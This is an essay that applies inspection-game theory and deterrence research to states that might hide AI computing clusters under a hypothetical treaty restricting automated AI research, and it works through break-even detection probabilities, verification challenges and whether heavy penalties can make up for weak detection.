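# How Likely Detection Must Be to Deter Hidden AI Computing Clusters Under a Treaty

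## Hidden clusters and the question of deterrence

A hidden cluster is a group of AI chips that a state keeps secret although a treaty requires it to declare them. No such treaty is in force, but since 2025 researchers have worked out in some detail what one could look like. Its purpose would be to restrict automated AI research, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The obvious weakness of such a treaty is that a government could sign it, open its known data centers to inspectors, and continue the forbidden research in a building it never declared. Whether a government would try this depends partly on how likely it thinks the other side is to find the building. The question of deterrence is how high that likelihood must be before cheating is no longer in the government's interest.

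### Why agreements count chips

AI companies already give their models a growing share of research work. IFP, a think tank in Washington, reviewed the evidence in a 2026 report and divided the work into software engineering, where models write the code for experiments and training runs, and "research taste", the judgment of which experiments are worth running. The length of engineering tasks that models can finish, measured by the time a person would need, has been doubling about every seven months. The evidence on taste is less clear but also suggests fast improvement. METR, an organization that measures AI abilities, made a simple forecast that AI will do more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032, and leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation by 2028. The effects of full automation are less certain, and IFP allowed that it might only keep progress on its present trend. The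 case for restricting it rests on the possibility that new capabilities would instead arrive so quickly that defenses lag behind, developers lose control of their models, or one company pulls far ahead of the rest.

All of this work needs chips. An automated researcher is a program, and each copy uses chips while it runs. Experiments use chips too, and training a new model can use thousands of them for months. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, said in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that the speed of AI progress "depends heavily on how much compute there is". Compute is the field's word for computing capacity.

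Chips are also the easiest ingredient to count. Anyone can copy a program in minutes, and people carry ideas in their heads. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) points out that chips are expensive and specialized, that frontier development takes thousands of them, and that they come from a concentrated supply chain.

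Because chips differ in computing power, analysts count them in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of an H100, a data-center chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to an earlier scenario by Kokotajlo's group, projected a world stock of 100 million H100-equivalents for December 2027. About 10,000 H100-equivalents draw 10 megawatts. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that xAI's Colossus, the most powerful AI supercomputer as of March 2025, had $7 billion of hardware and drew about 300 megawatts, as much power as 250,000 households use.

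### Two proposals

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligence (AI far better than humans at every mental task) to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. Their draft agreement of November 2025 would have the United States and China lead a coalition to stop progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations in total, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs alone. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the draft would have banned it. No one could keep AI chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility, and coalition governments would have to locate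 existing chips. The draft would also restrict some research, because better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given ability by a factor of about three each year. Enforcement would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to other means of disrupting a violator's project.

The other detailed proposal permits much more. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a year-by-year scenario built around a recommendation called Plan A, under which superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who contributed some of the plan's text, outlines the proposal. The United States and China take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace existing ones through customer records and other evidence, and move both into licensed data centers, or "whitesites", where each side's auditors can check the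 other's work. AI development then continues under a ceiling that both countries raise together. The planners estimate that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. If a rival hid the remaining 1.5% and used it to build the most dangerous military AI it could, they calculate that it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, meaning a lead that rivals can no longer undo or defend against.

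The plans differ most over those leftover chips. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the world's stock, and a limit of 16 fits that view. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision usual in training. If each sustains 40% of that, 16 of them would need about five years to reach the banned level of 10²⁴ operations, and 1,000 would need about a month. By that measure 1.5% is a lot, since it comes to 1.5 million of the 100 million H100-equivalents that AI 2027 projects. At the H100's efficiency, those chips would draw 1,500 megawatts, five times the power of Colossus in early 2025. In the interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo answers that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. His argument depends on how fast the open projects are allowed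 to go, and it would be much weaker under an agreement that stopped them.

Critics have also disputed the word "trustless", which Astral Codex Ten uses for a deal that is safe to sign even with a partner who is trying to cheat. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that each side would still have to trust the other's first declaration of its chips, as well as the inspectors and the monitoring hardware, and that many of the necessary systems do not exist yet. Of these objections, only the one about declarations concerns hidden clusters, because even a flawless audit of the whitesites can miss every chip that never reached one.

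### Politics in late 2026

Neither plan is close to adoption. Scher and colleagues wrote that the political will for their plan did not exist, and *AI 2040* put the chance of something like Plan A at 5 to 20%. But in July 2026, by IFP's count, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have since spoken in favor of managing the pace. IFP finds the word "pacing" vague and proposes setting thresholds for the riskiest kinds of automated research, then moving chips and people to other work when a company crosses one. It also wants the government to prepare now by building a fully verifiable data center and giving intelligence agencies their own means of monitoring computing capacity abroad.

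Governments have so far done little more than talk to each other about AI. In September 2026 the United States and China set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, according to statements from both governments quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on November 19, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety and Trump opposed global rules that might constrain the technology, as EconoTimes reported in *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Ng (2026) wrote in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that their dispute over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that the leaders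 had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). None of this limits either country's chips or gives either a right to inspect the other's data centers. There is therefore no record of states obeying or cheating on an AI treaty, and estimates of what would deter cheating have to come from game theory, models of AI progress, tests of detection methods and the history of arms control.

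### Checking what states declare and finding what they do not

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), splits verification into two tasks. Inspectors must check that the declared uses of AI chips are what the owner says they are, and that there are no undeclared uses. An undeclared use can be secret work on the chips of a known data center or a whole data center that nobody has reported. For deterring hidden clusters, the distinction that matters is whether inspectors know where the chips are.

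Where inspectors know a site exists, verification is largely an engineering problem. Baker and colleagues describe security features inside the chips, devices that intercept the traffic between chips, and sensors that compare a site's power use with the work it reports. Much of this equipment still needs development, but inspectors can install it, return to check it, and treat a refusal to let them in as a warning. They can do none of this at a site they don't know about. Scher and colleagues note that inspectors cannot rule out misuse of chips without first knowing where the chips are, and that an owner who wants to hide them can decline to install the software that would report them. Finding a hidden cluster therefore depends on other methods, such as supply records, power data, intelligence work and informants. Whether hiding chips is worth the risk depends on the odds that this search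 succeeds, rather than on the odds of catching cheating at declared sites. The two tasks still affect each other, because the harder it is to cheat inside a declared data center, the more a determined cheater will prefer to build an undeclared one.

The size of the cluster monitors must find matters a good deal. Baker and colleagues consider thousands of chips running for several months. The 16-chip limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues would require monitors to look for clusters small enough to fit in a closet.

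A state might hide chips from an agreement it had signed in order to gain an advantage, since a government that keeps working while its rival stops may come out far ahead. Baker and colleagues expect fear of this to keep states from limiting themselves at all unless they can verify that others do the same. The same fear also creates a defensive motive. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips, and a government that believes this may hide some of its own as insurance. A state seeking an advantage has to expect to lose by cheating before it is deterred, but one acting out of fear may instead need confidence that the other side's cheating would fail.

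Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that large secret state-run AI facilities probably did not exist yet, but smaller numbers of chips already move in secret. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, enough to buy about 430 H100s at the price Scher and colleagues use. That is far fewer chips than Colossus has but about 27 times a limit of 16, and it covers only the shipments that C4ADS could trace. The traders were evading American export controls, so the case offers some evidence of how chips can be moved secretly, but no evidence of how states would behave under a treaty.

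### Detection, penalties and payoff

Tram fares can illustrate the basic terms of deterrence. Suppose a tram line has no ticket gates, a ride costs €3, and a passenger whom an inspector finds without a ticket pays a €60 fine. The detection probability is the chance that an inspector checks the passenger during the trip, and the penalty is the €60 fine. The expected payoff of dodging the fare is the average gain or loss per trip over many trips. If inspectors check one trip in ten, a dodger saves €3 per ride but pays an average of €6 in fines, so buying a ticket is cheaper. If they check one trip in forty, fines average €1.50 per ride and dodging is cheaper. At one trip in twenty, the average fine equals the fare, so the break-even detection probability is 5%.

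The tram company could also keep checking one trip in forty and double the fine to €120, which brings the dodger back to break-even. With a fine of €6,000, it would need to check only one trip in 2,000. Heavy penalties may not make up for weak detection in the same way when the cheater is a state, so a treaty may not be able to rely on them if monitors miss nearly every hidden cluster. The tram company can enforce its fines in court, but no court can enforce a penalty against a nuclear power. The other parties may also shrink from a punishment that hurts them as much as the offender, and a government that expects to win everything may not care about sanctions at all.

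Inspectors also make mistakes. Suppose their card reader wrongly rejects one valid ticket in 1,000. If 2,000 of the 100,000 passengers they check are dodging the fare, the reader produces about 98 false alarms, which is tolerable beside 2,000 real cases. If only 20 are dodging, it produces about 100 false alarms, and most of the people it flags have paid. A €6,000 fine would then be outrageous. Under a treaty, a false alarm is a signal that a site or state is in violation when it is complying. Monitors would have thousands of ordinary data centers to assess and presumably very few hidden clusters to find, so more sensitive detection may bring many accusations against governments that have done nothing wrong. It is unclear how many false accusations an agreement could survive, and how much detection its members would have to give up to avoid them.

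The probability of detecting a hidden cluster means little without a period attached. The tram comparison fails here, because a free ride is worth €3 no matter when the inspector boards, and the company can still collect its fine. A hidden cluster becomes more valuable to its owner the longer it runs, and if its work produces a decisive advantage, discovering it a week later is of no use. Suppose monitors have a 90% chance of finding a cluster within ten years, and that their chance is the same in each year that it stays hidden. Their chance of finding it within the first two years is only about 37%. The 90% figure applies if a covert project needs a decade, as Plan A predicts, but the 37% figure applies if it needs only two years. The relevant figure therefore depends on how fast research in a hidden cluster could go.

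## The detection probability at which cheating stops paying

Let p be the probability that monitors find a hidden cluster in time for the other side to respond. A government considering building one has three possible outcomes to compare. If both sides comply, its payoff is C. If it cheats and monitors don't find the cluster in time, its payoff is T. If they find it in time, the other side responds and the cheater's payoff is R. Cheating tempts the government only if T is larger than C, and detection can deter it only if R is smaller than C.

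### Deriving the threshold

A cheater gets R with probability p and T with probability 1 − p, so the expected payoff of cheating is

p × R + (1 − p) × T, which equals T − p × (T − R).

Cheating fails to pay when this is no larger than C. Moving the terms around gives

p ≥ (T − C) / (T − R).

The right-hand side is the break-even detection probability. Its numerator is how much more a cheater gains by succeeding than by complying, and its denominator is the difference between the best and worst results of cheating. For the tram passenger, C = −3, T = 0 and R = −60, which gives the same 5% as before.

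In *Applications of Inspection Games*, Avenhaus (2004) derives an equivalent condition for a state under an arms control treaty, with the payoff from compliance set at zero. Officials and political scientists had often complained that such analyses treat a state that has ratified a treaty as a potential violator. Avenhaus answers that nobody can show that compliance is a state's best choice without working out what the state would get by violating the treaty.

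In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) gives an example of two rival powers that agree to pause frontier AI. Survival is worth 1 to each government, and sole strategic control is worth another 4. If both comply, each has half the control, the chance of catastrophe is 10% and pausing subtracts 0.2, so C = 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5. A government that breaks out in secret gets all the control, but it loses 0.8 to the project and faces a 20% chance of catastrophe, so T = 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2. If the other side finds out in time, it restarts its own program and the two race for equal shares of control with a 40% chance of catastrophe, so R = 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0. Gan says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, so the example illustrates a method and is not an estimate.

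With these payoffs, a cheater gains 0.7 if undetected and loses 1.5 if caught, so the break-even detection probability is 0.7 / 2.2, or about 32%. Cheating would be a bad bet even if monitors missed two out of three hidden clusters. But this threshold only describes incentives. Gan points out that a government that cheats anyway at this threshold still succeeds 68% of the time, which gives its neighbors little assurance.

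### A larger prize

If C and R stay fixed, the threshold rises quickly as T, the payoff from undetected cheating, grows.

| Payoff of undetected cheating (T) | Gain over complying (T − C) | Break-even detection probability | Highest tolerable chance of escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 0.7 | 32% | 68% |
| 10 | 7.5 | 83% | 17% |
| 20 | 17.5 | 92% | 8% |
| 100 | 97.5 | 98.5% | 1.5% |

The last column is easier to reason about than the one before it because the highest chance of escape that still deters cheating, (C − R) / (T − R), or 1.5 / (T − 1) here, halves each time T − R doubles. It never reaches zero, but finding 98.5% of hidden clusters is much harder than finding a third of them.

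C and R may not stay fixed as T rises. In Gan's formulas, a higher value of control also raises the payoff of complying, because a government that complies keeps half the control. If T reaches 10 for that reason, C rises to about 6.3 and R to about 3.6, and the threshold is 57% instead of 83%. However valuable control becomes, the threshold never exceeds 70%. The steeper rise in the table applies when winning alone brings a benefit that half the control does not come close to matching, such as the ability to disarm a rival. A decisive advantage may well be such a benefit.

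The detection probability needed to deter cheating also depends on how much a government values complying. With T and R as in the running example, a government that values the treaty at 2.9 instead of 2.5 is deterred by a 14% detection probability, while one that values it at 1.5 requires 77%. The two sides are unlikely to value it equally. Astral Codex Ten reports that the planners behind Plan A expect an enforced tie to appeal to China because it is losing the race, and by the same reasoning a tie should appeal less to the country that is ahead. Monitoring therefore has to meet the higher of the two governments' thresholds.

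### Beliefs, risk and suspicion

A government decides whether to cheat based on the detection probability it believes, which may be far from the true one. Suppose monitors have a 50% chance of finding a cluster, but the government thinks they have a 20% chance. It expects 0.2 × 1.0 + 0.8 × 3.2 = 2.76 from cheating, more than the 2.5 from complying, so it cheats. If the true chance is 10% but the government thinks it is 40%, it expects only 2.32 from cheating, so it complies. A detection method that nobody outside an intelligence agency suspects therefore deters no one, however well it works. Telling other governments about the method may deter them, but it may also help them evade it.

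Outsiders' estimates are not much firmer. In an online discussion of Plan A, one participant put the chance that espionage would uncover a covert project at over 70%, at least in a world that had already dismantled its chip industry. In the running example, a 70% chance of detection would deter governments that believed it as long as T stayed below 6. But officials who want a secret project approved have an incentive to quote a lower figure.

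The formula also assumes that governments compare average payoffs, which they may not do. At the 32% threshold, cheating offers a 68% chance of 3.2 and a 32% chance of 1.0, while complying gives 2.5 for certain. A cautious government would comply at that threshold, while a reckless one would cheat. One way to model caution is to use the square root of each payoff, so that large gains count for less, which lowers the threshold to 26%. Using the square instead models recklessness and raises the threshold to 43%. Even a cautious government is hard to deter when the prize is large: with T = 10, the square-root model still requires a detection probability of 73%.

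The formula also assumes that the other side complies. The threshold rises if a government suspects that its rival is cheating. Gan assigns a payoff of 0.6 to a government that keeps its promise while its rival breaks out unanswered. If both cheat, they end up in the race, which has a payoff of 1.0. Suppose the government thinks there is an even chance that the rival has a hidden cluster, and that monitors are equally good at finding clusters on both sides. Keeping this government honest then requires a detection probability of about 42%, or about 74% if the government is 90% sure that the rival is cheating. Better monitoring makes the government's own cheating riskier and the rival's cheating less likely to succeed.

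### Whether shared fear removes the temptation

After the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, readers argued online about whether a government that agrees to restrict AI research, presumably because it thinks the research is dangerous, would still want to do it in secret. One held that in any world with enough political will for such restrictions, neither the United States nor China would want a covert project, because both would be afraid of AI. Another replied that each country could still gain power over the other by building AI somewhat more capable than the level that is best for both. If the two governments were very afraid, they would agree on a lower limit and then have the same reason to exceed it.

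Gan's payoffs help show what divides them. T is the chance of avoiding catastrophe times 5, minus 0.8. If a government puts the danger of its own secret project at 20%, T is the original 3.2. At 30%, T drops to 2.7 and the break-even detection probability drops to 12%. At 34%, T equals C, and the government would leave the project alone even with no chance of detection. The first reader is therefore right about a government that is fearful enough, and that government need not think disaster is close to certain.

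But these figures assume that the only way to cheat is to run the most dangerous project available. A frightened government could instead go slightly past the limit. Suppose a smaller project raises the chance of catastrophe only from 10% to 12% and wins three-quarters of the control instead of all of it. At the same cost of 0.8, its expected payoff is 0.88 × 4 − 0.8 = 2.72, which is still more than the payoff from complying. The second reader's argument therefore still holds, although a detection probability of only 13% is now enough to make this project unattractive. Fear lowers the threshold in both cases but doesn't reliably bring it to zero. A smaller project also needs fewer chips, so it may be harder to find.

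The first reader also thought that countries sometimes keep their word out of honor, even when breaking it would benefit them. The critic agreed but called this a different reason, arguing that fear determines what limit the parties want, while honor, transparency and similar factors determine whether they keep to it. In the formula, honor acts as a loss that a cheater suffers whether or not anyone finds out. In the running example, a loss of 0.7 would be enough to make monitoring unnecessary.

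Another participant in the AI Futures Project discussion considered a future in which both governments know an algorithm so efficient that either could run superintelligence unnoticed. Each government would have to be much more convinced of the danger to refuse to run it, knowing that the other could, than to sign the agreement in the first place. The payoffs support this, because a government prefers a treaty to an open race if C is larger than R, which it is by a wide margin in the example, but will refuse to cheat when nobody can see only if C is at least as large as T.

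Fear of catastrophe can even weaken deterrence, because it also affects the government that is supposed to respond. After finding a cluster, that government can restart its own program and race, or stay paused and accept a payoff of 0.6. If it puts the chance of catastrophe in a race above about 53%, it values the race at less than 0.6 and would rather stay paused. A cheater who knows this expects a payoff of T whether or not monitors find the cluster. Using the much higher risks in Plan A's own scenario, Gan also finds that no amount of monitoring deters a breakout at the start of the pause.

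### When monitors decide how hard to look

The analysis so far takes p as given, but monitors choose how much to search, and searching takes money and attention. A state has less reason to cheat if it expects a thorough search, while monitors who expect compliance have less reason to search. Each side's best choice depends on the other's, so this is a problem for game theory. In the simplest version, the monitor either searches or does not, and the state either cheats or complies. The payoffs in the table come from *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013), with the state's payoff first in each cell.

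| | Monitor searches | Monitor does not search |
|---|---|---|
| State cheats | −1, 1 | 2, −2 |
| State complies | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

No cell in this table is stable. If the state complies, the monitor would rather save the cost of searching, but once the monitor stops searching, the state would rather cheat. The monitor then wants to search again, and the state goes back to complying. The only equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on by changing only its own, is for both sides to act unpredictably.

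Let s be the probability that the monitor searches. Cheating gives the state −1 × s + 2 × (1 − s), or 2 − 3s, and complying gives it 0. The two are equal at s = 2/3, which is the break-even detection probability for these payoffs. Now let v be the probability that the state cheats. Searching gives the monitor v − (1 − v), or 2v − 1, and not searching gives it −2v. These are equal at v = 1/4. In equilibrium, the monitor searches two-thirds of the time and the state cheats a quarter of the time. The state therefore cheats without being searched one time in twelve.

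Some cheating persists because searching would not be worthwhile without it. If the state cheated less than a quarter of the time, the monitor would do better to stop searching, and cheating would again benefit the state. The quarter is better read as the probability the monitor assigns to a particular government having decided to cheat, or as the share of cheaters among many governments in the same position, since governments don't decide at random whether to build a data center.

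Avenhaus applies the same kind of game to ticket inspection in Munich, where the frequency of checks roughly matched the theory. In equilibrium, fines should also just cover the cost of the inspectors, but in 1997 the city treasurer complained that they brought in only about half that much. Avenhaus suggests that one cause was that habitual fare dodgers recognized the inspectors before they could check anyone. A state with good intelligence on its monitors would have a similar advantage.

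The table assumes that a search always finds an existing cluster. If a search succeeds only half the time, the detection probability is half the probability of a search, so monitors in the running example would have to search 64% of the time to reach the required 32%. If a search succeeds less than 32% of the time, even constant searching cannot deter cheating. With a prize of 10, a search must succeed at least 83% of the time. For hidden clusters, the success rate may limit deterrence more than the frequency of searches, since money can pay for more searches but cannot make up for methods that miss most clusters.

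### Dresher's inspector, with more months than visits

Inspection games began with nuclear arms control. In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, Dresher (1962) considered an inspector who can examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as goods from an assembly line under a production limit or seismic events under a nuclear test ban. In *On the Inspection Game*, Ferguson and Melolidakis restate the problem as a series of stages, only some of which the inspector can inspect. The violator may cheat once and sees each inspection as it happens. Each stage is a two-by-two game like the one above, except that the players must also consider later stages.

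The smallest case has two months and one visit. Suppose an undetected violation is worth 1 to the state, a violation that the inspector catches costs it 1, and compliance is worth 0. The inspector does better to visit in the first month with probability 1/3, and otherwise save the visit for the second, than to choose the month by coin toss. With probability 1/3, cheating in the first month and waiting are both worth 1/3 to the state. With a coin toss, cheating in the first month is worth nothing on average, but waiting is worth 1/2, because half the time the visit comes in the first month and leaves the state free to cheat in the second.

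von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, gives a general solution that includes Dresher's. With the same payoffs over twelve months, the state's expected gain from looking for an opening is 0.85 if the inspector has one visit, 0.55 with three and 0.18 with six. Even six visits in twelve months do not bring it to zero, because the state can count them and wait for the inspector to run out.

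That advantage disappears if the state cannot see the visits. In the two-month case, an inspector who picks the month by coin toss and inspects in secret catches the state half the time, whichever month it chooses to cheat, and the state's expected gain falls from 1/3 to zero. Inspectors can hardly hide a visit to a declared data center, but analysts can search satellite images or customs records for traces of an undeclared one without the owner knowing when.

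### Announcing the odds

In the games so far, neither side can commit to a strategy in advance. *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game* (Maschler, 1966) lets the inspector do so by announcing the probabilities with which it will inspect. The state cannot do the same, because it has already promised to comply and cannot reasonably announce the probability that it will break that promise. The inspector announces only probabilities, so the timing of an inspection can stay secret.

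In the two-by-two game, suppose the monitor announces that it will search two-thirds of the time, or slightly more, and everyone believes it. The state then no longer gains from cheating, so the probability that it cheats drops from a quarter to zero, although the monitor searches about as often as before. The monitor must keep searching at that rate even when the state complies. In von Stengel's version of Dresher's game, if the inspector commits to the same random schedule as before, the state likewise complies as long as any inspections remain. In the two-month case, this cuts the overall chance of a violation from 5/9 to 1/3. The state still cheats when the only inspection comes in the first month, which happens a third of the time.

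With the payoffs in the table, a monitor that commits to searching two-thirds of the time finds nothing and loses 0.67, compared with only 0.5 in the original equilibrium, so it would rather tolerate some cheating. Commitment becomes the better option once the monitor's loss from an undetected violation exceeds 4, instead of the 2 in the table. For a treaty meant to prevent a decisive advantage, the loss from a missed cluster is presumably much higher than 4, which makes commitment attractive.

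The monitor's commitment to search also has to be believable. After a state has complied for several years, the monitor still has the same reason to save money, and the state knows it. A treaty can help by fixing the search effort in advance, for example by creating a standing inspectorate with its own budget and a required number of inspections each year. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, consider this kind of leadership, in which the inspector commits first, a natural fit for inspection problems. Avenhaus extends the idea to inspectors who sometimes raise false alarms, and finds that they can still induce compliance by announcing how sensitive their tests will be.

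### Tsebelis on penalties

In a series of papers from 1989 onward, the political scientist George Tsebelis argued that in games where no player commits to a strategy in advance, raising the penalty reduces enforcement and leaves the amount of crime unchanged. Franckx (2002), in *Penalty and crime with lumpy choices*, contrasts this with the economist Gary Becker's 1968 advice to combine the highest possible penalties with the lowest possible chance of catching offenders.

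The table illustrates Tsebelis's argument. If the state's loss from being caught rises from 1 to 4, its payoff from cheating becomes 2 − 6s, so it breaks even when the monitor searches one-third of the time instead of two-thirds. The state still cheats a quarter of the time, because that rate leaves the monitor indifferent between searching and not searching, and the monitor's payoffs have not changed. But the monitor now searches half as often, so the chance that the state cheats without the monitor searching doubles from one in twelve to one in six.

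Jack Hirshleifer and Eric Rasmusen replied in 1992 that police usually announce a policy and stick to it, in which case penalties do matter. Their point holds with the same numbers. With the penalty at 4, a monitor that commits itself needs to search only a third of the time to stop all cheating. It then loses 0.33 instead of the 0.5 it loses without commitment, so the heavier penalty makes commitment worthwhile when it was not before. They also objected that Tsebelis allows only all-or-nothing choices, and showed that penalties reduce crime when offenders and police can adjust their efforts by degrees. This objection also applies to treaties, because hidden clusters can vary in size. Tsebelis answered in 1993 with a model in which even large changes in penalties do not change offenders' behavior. Franckx, looking at cases with a few distinct levels of violation and no commitment, concludes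 that small changes in penalties do not affect how often people violate, but large ones can change which violations they consider.

Other critics dispute the assumption that a penalty matters only to the offender. *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?*, a working paper on tax evasion, calls Tsebelis's result misleading because the two sides' payoffs are not independent. In the general game that Kolokoltsov and colleagues solve, the inspector keeps the fine, and the probability of violation is the cost of inspection divided by the product of the chance that an inspection succeeds and the sum of the loot and the fine. If the loot is 2, raising the fine from 1 to 4 doubles that sum and halves the probability of violation. Weissing and Ostrom (1991), in *Crime and Punishment*, judged that the criticism had not undermined Tsebelis's wider complaint that policy analysts wrongly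 treat people as part of the environment instead of as players who respond.

Nobody collects a fine from a state that hides AI chips, and punishing the state also hurts the punisher, so a harsher penalty may lower the monitor's payoff as well as the state's. If catching a cheater is worth 0 instead of 1 to the monitor in the table, the state's probability of cheating rises from a quarter to a third. Intelligence agencies would do much of the searching for hidden clusters. Other governments cannot observe their effort, and a treaty is unlikely to fix their budgets, so they are closer to Tsebelis's police than to Maschler's inspector. A treaty with severe penalties could tempt their governments to spend less on searching.

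## Whether heavy penalties can make up for weak detection

Heavier penalties might make up for weak monitoring by lowering R, the payoff to a government when monitors find its hidden cluster in time. In the running example with a prize of T = 10, a finding only restarts the race, which leaves the cheater with 1.0, and the break-even detection probability is 83%. If the penalty left the cheater with −5, the threshold would fall to 7.5 / 15, or 50%. If it left the cheater with −20, the threshold would be 7.5 / 30, or 25%, and monitors could miss three out of four clusters.

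### Becker's case for rare, severe punishment

The economist Gary Becker gave this argument its general form in *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968). As with the tram fines, halving the chance of conviction and doubling the punishment leaves the average punishment unchanged but saves money on police and courts. If offenders care only about the average, society therefore does best with a tiny chance of conviction and an enormous punishment. The argument is stronger for offenders who dislike risk, because a rare, severe punishment deters them more than a frequent, mild one with the same average, and it reverses for offenders who enjoy risk.

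Suppose undetected cheating is worth 10 to a government and complying is worth 2.5. A 50% chance of being caught and ending up with −5 lowers the average payoff of cheating to 2.5, and so does a 25% chance of ending up with −20. A cautious government would fear the −20 more, but a reckless one would focus on the 75% chance of gaining 10.

Becker did not recommend extreme punishments in every case. Juries may refuse to convict when a sentence seems too harsh, and some punishments burden society as well as the offender. A fine transfers money, but a prison needs guards and buildings. In Becker's model, the greater the burden on everyone else, the lighter the optimal punishment and the higher the optimal chance of conviction. Trade sanctions and air strikes are much more like prison than a fine, so by the same analysis, treaty members should rely less on severity and spend more on detection.

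The penalty also has to grow with the prize, as these thresholds show.

| Payoff of a detected cheater (R) | Threshold at T = 3.2 | Threshold at T = 10 | Threshold at T = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 32% | 83% | 98.5% |
| −0.8 | 18% | 69% | 97% |
| −5 | 9% | 50% | 93% |
| −20 | 3% | 25% | 81% |

The row for −0.8 marks a practical limit on how severe a penalty can be. In Gan's example a catastrophe is worth 0 and a secret project costs 0.8, so a cheater whose project was certain to end in catastrophe would get −0.8. A payoff of −5 therefore means a punishment that the government considers far worse than the catastrophe the treaty exists to prevent. Such a punishment is hard to imagine, except perhaps for leaders who fear their own overthrow more than anything that might happen to their country. If nothing is worse than catastrophe, no penalty can bring the threshold below 69% for a prize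 of 10, or below 97% for a prize of 100. Penalties can lower the threshold much further when the prize is small.

### What criminologists find

Becker knew that judges often thought the chance of conviction mattered more than the sentence, and pointed out that in his model this would mean offenders prefer risk. Later research mostly supports the judges' view. Reviewing the field, Durlauf and Nagin found little evidence that harsher punishments deter strongly, but very substantial evidence that more certain ones do. In *Deterrence*, Nagin narrows the claim further, arguing that the certainty of being caught is what deters, whatever the severity of the consequences.

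Nagin's discussion of imprisonment relies mostly on five studies. One compared two groups of Californians under the state's "three strikes" law. The first group had two convictions for serious felonies and faced 25 years or more for a third. The second had also stood trial for a second serious felony but were convicted of a lesser offense. Arrest rates were about 20% lower in the first group, a real effect but a small one for such a long sentence. A program in Richmond, Virginia, that brought much longer federal sentences for gun crimes had no apparent effect on homicide. Two more studies looked at young people who reached the age at which they would be tried as adults. In Florida, offending barely changed when people turned 18. In a national survey, young men's estimates of their chance of going to jail for car theft rose by about five percentage points, but their reported behavior showed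 no convincing change.

The remaining study, a randomized trial of ways to make people pay overdue fines, found that the threat of a short but nearly certain spell in jail gave offenders a powerful incentive to pay. Nagin reads the five results together as a case of diminishing returns, in which the first few days or months of punishment deter and extra years on top of a long sentence add little. The trial also illustrates that even a nearly certain consequence must be unpleasant to deter people.

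The deterrent effect of swift punishment is less settled. Tyler (2025) ranks the likelihood of punishment first, its speed second and its severity last. Nagin is more cautious about speed, which researchers have seldom measured, and notes that its effect is unclear even in theory, since a person may prefer to get a prison term over with.

How much of this applies to governments is debatable. Many offenders are young or impulsive, while a government plans a secret data center for years and can employ people to consider remote consequences, so severity may matter more to states than to individual offenders. Nagin also suggests that arrest deters partly because family, friends and employers turn against the offender, however light the sentence, and governments may be less sensitive to disapproval. The weak results for severity come mostly from lengthening sentences that were already long, whereas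 a state that cheats on a treaty often has little to fear at present. Even a modest penalty may therefore deter it considerably, if the penalty is reliable.

Better detection can also reduce the value of evasion, which heavier penalties do not. *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections* (1989) accounts for the effect of inspections on both this value and the chance of discovery. A government that has to hide from good monitors may have to build a smaller cluster or run it more slowly. If that cuts the value of evasion from 10 to 6, the threshold drops from 83% to 70% with the same penalty.

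### After detection

No court can sentence a state that breaks a treaty, so the other parties have to decide how to respond. Fred Iklé, who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, examined this problem in a RAND study, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), and a *Foreign Affairs* article, "After Detection—What?" (1961). Arms control experts were then focused on how to detect secret nuclear tests. Iklé argued that even a very high probability of detection will not deter a government that expects to discourage, get around or withstand the other parties' response.

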